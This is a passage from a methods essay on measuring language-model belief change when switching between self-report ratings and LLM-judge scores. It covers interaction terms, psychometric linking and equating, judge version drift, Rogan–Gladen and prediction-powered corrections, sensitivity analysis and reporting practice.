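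(P₊ − P₀) + (P₋ − P₀) = P₊ + P₋ − 2P₀,

where the offset of the first instrument comes back doubled. Nor does the loading cancel, so two instruments can still give different values of s for the same change in belief. A ceiling on the scale also lowers s. And a model that merely echoes whichever side it heard last will produce a large s without changing its mind.

s also depends on the labels being right. Jhang read 20 of the sentences without seeing their labels and agreed with 17 of them. Of the other three sentences, two seemed to have no effect and one pointed the opposite way from its label. Errors like these pull s towards zero. Because the labels give only a direction, we can't use s to tell whether the model moved far enough.

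### A protocol for the rent-control study

Suppose the researcher wants to know how debates affect a model's policy beliefs in general, and has 200 claims, including the one about rent control. For each claim, the researcher saves the conversation before the debate, then has one copy go through the debate and another read filler. At each of the three points (before the debate, after the debate, and after the filler), one fresh copy rates the claim and a second writes a short statement, which a blinded judge scores. Suppose the averages over all 200 claims are the four numbers from earlier, plus two for the filler.

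| | Before | After filler | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 80 | 79 | 74 |
| Judge | 62 | 61 | 55 |

Compared with the filler, the debate lowered the self-report by 5 points and the judge's score by 6. For the four readings before and after the debate, the statistical model is

reading = level of the claim + g × judge + t × after + d × judge × after + error,

where "judge" is 1 for a judge's score and 0 for a self-report, and "after" is 1 once the debate is over. The average level is 80, g is −18, t is −6 and d is −1. These add up to 55, the judge's score after the debate. The mixed-instrument comparison reports g + t + d = −25 and calls it a change of belief. Here t is the change in the self-report, g is the gap between the instruments before the debate, and d is the channel-by-time interaction.

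To estimate the uncertainty in d, the researcher draws 200 claims at random with replacement, keeps all the readings of each drawn claim together, and recalculates d. The middle 95% of the values from 5,000 repetitions form the interval. The claims are the sampling unit because readings of one claim resemble each other. Asking each question ten times measures these 200 claims more precisely but doesn't add claims. Joshi likewise resamples whole games, and *Not All Flips Are Conformity* resamples questions along with all five agents' answers. If a dozen of the 200 claims concern rent control, the researcher should resample whole topics.

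An interval for d that includes zero doesn't prove that the interaction is negligible. For example, the difference between the old testing program's original games and a later rerun was −0.017, with an interval from −0.048 to +0.016, but Joshi doesn't treat this as evidence that nothing had changed. The original run had only 60 games, so no number of new games could have made the interval narrow enough.

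To call the interaction negligible, the researcher must decide beforehand the smallest interaction that would matter. If that limit is 3 points, half the change in the self-report, the standard equivalence test requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −3 and +3. If d varies between claims with a standard deviation of 20 points, the result depends on the number of claims.

| Claims | Standard error | 90% interval for d | Within ±3? |
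|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.4 | −3.3 to +1.3 | No |
| 400 | 1.0 | −2.6 to +0.6 | Yes |

With 200 claims, the interaction is not statistically significant, but the researcher also can't show that it is small. The interval falls within the limit with 400 claims, so the researcher can treat the average gap as constant and subtract the same 18 points in similar debates. If the interval had fallen outside the limit, the researcher would need to report the change on each channel separately instead of converting between them.

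An interaction can appear even when both channels reflect the same belief. Here the unequal loadings account for all of the −1, which disappears when anchors put both channels on one scale.

A small average can also hide large differences between claims. If d is +19 for half of them and −21 for the other half, the average is still −1 and the standard deviation is still about 20. Subtracting 18 points would then give roughly the right average but the wrong answer for every claim, so the researcher should report the spread of d as well as its mean.

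If the researcher is interested only in the rent control claim, they should run many debates about it from the same saved state and resample those debates, rather than sample 200 claims. A single debate may have gone badly for the model by chance.

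## What can be recovered when the first state can no longer be read?

Suppose the rent-control researcher has no saved state, only an old log with the model's rating of 80 and the debate transcript, and the developer has since retired the model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the loss of models for comparative studies among the downsides of retirement. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but outside researchers can't query a model whose weights are in storage.

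If the log contains anything the model wrote about rent control before the debate, such as an opening statement, the current judge can score both that text and the closing one, so both scores come from the same instrument. Otherwise, the researcher has to estimate from the 80 what score the judge would have given.

### Converting one reading into the other

Testing companies have a similar problem when applicants take different tests. Psychometricians call converting scores from one test to another linking, and *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes the standard methods. In the simplest design, one group of people takes both tests. The counterpart here is a bridging sample, a set of other claims for which the log holds both a rating and a text from the same point in a conversation. Suppose the sample has 100 claims, the ratings average 68 with a standard deviation of 12,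 and the judge's scores average 48 with a standard deviation of 14.

| Method | Rule | 80 becomes | Change to 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Subtract the difference between the averages | 60 | −5 |
| Linear | Keep the same number of standard deviations from the average | 62 | −7 |
| Equipercentile | Keep the same percentile rank | 64 | −9 |
| Regression | Predict the judge's score from the rating | 55 | 0 |

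The linear conversion is 48 + (14 / 12) × (80 − 68) = 62, the same result the two anchor claims gave earlier. The equipercentile conversion gives 64, assuming that a rating of 80 and a judge's score of 64 both have a percentile rank of 85. This method can fit a curved relationship, but it needs more data than the linear one. The regression multiplies the linear method's slope by the correlation between the two readings. At a correlation of 0.5 it gives 48 + 0.5 × 14 = 55, so the debate appears to have changed nothing.

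The regression gives the better guess for a single claim, because the judge would give claims rated 80 about 55 on average. The linear method matches the mean and spread of the two sets of scores. For an average over claims like those in the bridging sample, the choice of method hardly matters, since the mean, linear and regression methods all convert a rating of 68 to 48.

Moses reports Dorans's rule that two scales should be aligned only if their scores correlate at .866 or more. At that correlation, a regression halves the uncertainty about the second score. At a correlation of .5, it reduces the uncertainty by only 13%, so a 95% range for the judge's missing score would run from about 31 to 79. Few of the correlations between channels in the earlier sections reach .866. A link may therefore support a statement about many claims without settling the rent-control result.

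### Equating and concordance

Equating is the strongest kind of link, because it makes scores interchangeable. Moses gives six requirements, which Holland and Dorans compiled:

- both tests measure the same thing;
- the conditions of measurement are the same;
- both tests are highly and equally reliable;
- people at every level of ability have no reason to prefer one test;
- the conversion is the same in every subpopulation;
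- converting back returns the original score.

Real tests rarely meet all of these perfectly. A self-report and a judge's score clearly fail the second, since the self-report is the model's answer to a question and the score is a rating of an essay.

A concordance only matches the distributions of two different tests in one group. A linear link gives the converted ratings the same mean and standard deviation as the judge's scores in the bridging sample, whatever the two instruments measure, and it could align two columns of random numbers in the same way.

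Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, use the fifth requirement to check whether tests can be equated. An equating function should be the same in every population, while a link between tests that cannot be equated may vary. For example, Moses reports that the conversion between total scores on the ACT and SAT, the two main American college admission tests, differed for women and men, largely because mathematics made up 25% of the ACT total and 50% of the SAT total.

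For a language model, the subpopulations could be topics. Suppose half of the bridging claims concern housing and half concern trade. A rating of 80 converts to 62 overall, but to 58 on the housing claims alone and 66 on the trade claims. Dorans and Holland propose taking the root-mean-square difference between the subgroup links and the overall link, then dividing it by the standard deviation of the target scale. Here that is 4 / 14, or 0.29. Kolen and Brennan suggest also comparing the subgroups directly, because an average can obscure the difference between them, which is 8 points here. Using the housing link instead of the overall link reduces the estimated fall after the debate from 7 points to 3.

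### When the model or the judge changes

A researcher without a bridging sample from the retired model might collect one from its successor. This assumes that both models use the rating scale the same way and that their writing affects the judge the same way, which the researcher can't confirm from the log. Moses warns that some of the most serious linking errors come from estimating a conversion in one group and applying it to another.

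A link can also fail because the judge has changed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how older and newer versions of three open-weight judges scored the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third of the proposals, but more lenient by 0.43 on the strongest third. The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different rationale for each.

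Zhang and Yang recommend recalibrating if only the level of the scores has moved, rescoring if the order of the proposals has changed, and withholding the judge if its scores no longer distinguish the proposals. A conversion formula is a weak substitute for rescoring. For both Qwen and Gemma, a straight line fitted to the whole pool accounted for less than 8% of the variation in the gap between proposals.

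The rent-control researcher can usually avoid this problem, because saved texts remain available after a model is retired. The current judge can rescore every old text, including those in the bridging sample. Testing programmes likewise have new human raters score a set of old answers.

If the researcher can't rescore everything, a fixed set of human-labelled texts can serve as anchor items to show whether the judge has changed. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the current judge rescore such a set at regular intervals, which detected an unannounced switch between two Gemini versions in all 60 test runs. This method would miss the problem that *PromptOps* (2026) describes, where the judge stays the same but agrees less with people because the cases have changed. A debate could cause this problem by changing how a model writes.

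### Correcting a judge's errors

If the judge gives yes/no verdicts, human labels can correct its error rates. Rogan and Gladen published the standard formula for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978):

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 finds that 25% of a model's statements support their claims before an event and 55% do afterwards. The corrected rates are 0.15 / 0.75 = 20% and 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%. The raw change of 30 points therefore understates the real change of 40 points by a quarter, even though the researcher used the same judge both times.

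*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula works only if the judge does better than chance, since otherwise the denominator is zero or negative. The error rates must also be right for each occasion. Suppose the true share stays at 20%, but the model starts to hedge its rejections and the judge's specificity drops to 0.80. The judge now passes 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 33% of the statements. Correcting this with the old error rates gives 31%, so the correction enlarges the false rise from 8 points to 11.

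This enlargement was much worse in Fiedler's biology comparison. One model's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than the other's, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Gemma 4 31B, put it 11.5 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 21.8 points behind. Estimating the error rates separately for each model put it 6.6 points behind, with an interval from 64 points behind to 35 points ahead.

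Estimating the error rates takes many human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* considers a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 that passes 30% of the texts. Even with unlimited texts to judge, a 95% interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 human labels. With very few labels, the correction can give impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses more labels, estimating a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 from 164 labelled pairs of review comments. But it assumes the error rates are constant when it applies them to 65,704 pairs.

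Correcting the two totals doesn't reveal which claims changed. *Estimating disease rates from a diagnostic test* (Yanagawa and Gladen, 1984) warns that using the same test twice gives rates of new disease and recovery that are far from the true rates. Suppose the same 20 of 100 statements support their claims both times. If the judge above makes independent errors each time, it will change its verdict on about 20 of the 100, even though none of the model's positions has changed.

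### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference skips the error rates and estimates the judge's average bias directly:

estimate = judge's average on all texts − (judge's average − human average on the labelled texts).

Prediction-powered inference works for scores from 0 to 100 as well as for yes/no verdicts. If the judge passes 55% of all the later statements, and passes 5 percentage points fewer than people do in the labelled sample, the estimate is 60%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate in large samples, if the labelled texts are a random sample of all the texts. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts carry little information, so with a poor judge the result depends mostly on the human labels.

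The random-sample condition matters in a before-and-after study. In the example, the share of statements the judge passes is 5 points too low after the event but 5 points too high before it, because the true share was lower then. If the researcher labels only later texts and adds the resulting 5-point correction on both occasions, the estimates are 30% and 60%, and the change between them is still the raw 30 points. The Rogan–Gladen formula would give the correct change of 40 points, as long as the error rates had stayed the same. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* reports the same contrast in simulations where the true share differs between the labelled and the judged texts.

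Since the texts survive, the researcher should have people label a random sample from each occasion, which accounts for changes in both the true share and the error rates. A very poor judge can still distort the estimate. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ with separate labels for each model got the direction right but estimated a lead of 13.7 points instead of 4.8.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives practical thresholds based on simulations. The accompanying software requires at least 15 human labels. A judge is worth using if its squared correlation with human scores is at least 0.4, and too poor to use below 0.2. The correction is still necessary when agreement is high. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive from raw judge scores peaked when agreement was "almost perfect", presumably because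 a small bias is easier to detect when there is little noise.

Both corrections estimate how people would have read the model's text, but neither converts the early rating of 80 into such a reading. A researcher who has only that rating still needs a link between ratings and readings.

### How large a gap would erase the finding?

With no bridging sample at all, the researcher can still calculate how large an artifact would explain the result. If the gap is the judge's score minus the self-report for the same state, then

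real change on the judge's scale = −25 − gap.

A gap of −25 would account for the whole fall. If the fall is an average over many claims with a standard error of 1.4, a gap of about −22 is enough to make the 95% interval reach zero. The next table applies some published gaps to the rent-control case, assuming that each switch lowers the reading.

| Change of instrument | Size of gap | Real change if the gap were this large |
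|---|---|---|
| Judge updated from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 (Zhang and Yang) | 0.73 SD, or about 10 points | −15 |
| Telephone to web, largest gap (Pew) | 18 points | −7 |
| Scoring rule for five estimates (Jhang) | 21 points | −4 |
| Text before a fixed answer (Kim and Kang) | 58 points | +33 |

The first row uses the judge's standard deviation of 14 from the bridging example. None of these figures is an upper limit for a switch from self-report to judge.

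Measuring that exact switch in several models that are still available would give a better range. If the gap ran from −8 to −27 points across six of them, the real change would lie between −17 and +2, assuming the retired model was no more unusual than the six. The researcher could then say that the belief probably weakened.

The same approach works for an unknown error rate. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), nobody had measured the specificity of a judge that monitored transaction agents, so the study recalculated the corrected rate under several assumed values. This was impossible for one batch, in which the judge flagged nothing although people confirmed 23 defects. The formula can't return a positive number when the observed rate is zero.

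### What to disclose

For each reading, a paper should give the full prompt, the response scale, the scoring rule and the exact version of the model that answered. If a judge model scored the answers, the paper should also give the rubric, the judge's version on each occasion, and whether the current version rescored the older texts. It should report the number of refusals and unscorable answers separately for each occasion, along with the value, if any, they were assigned.

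Fiedler recommends that a paper name any correction it uses, say whether the two things it compares share one set of error rates, and report those rates with intervals. If the judge is poor or its error rates differ between the two, the paper should make a weaker claim instead of picking the most favourable estimate.

The paper should also print all four cells of the comparison, including the empty ones.

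| | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 80 | Not measured: model retired |
| Judge | Not measured: no earlier text | 55 |

The researcher should state beneath the table that a 25-point gap between the instruments would explain the whole difference, and give any evidence of how large that gap is.
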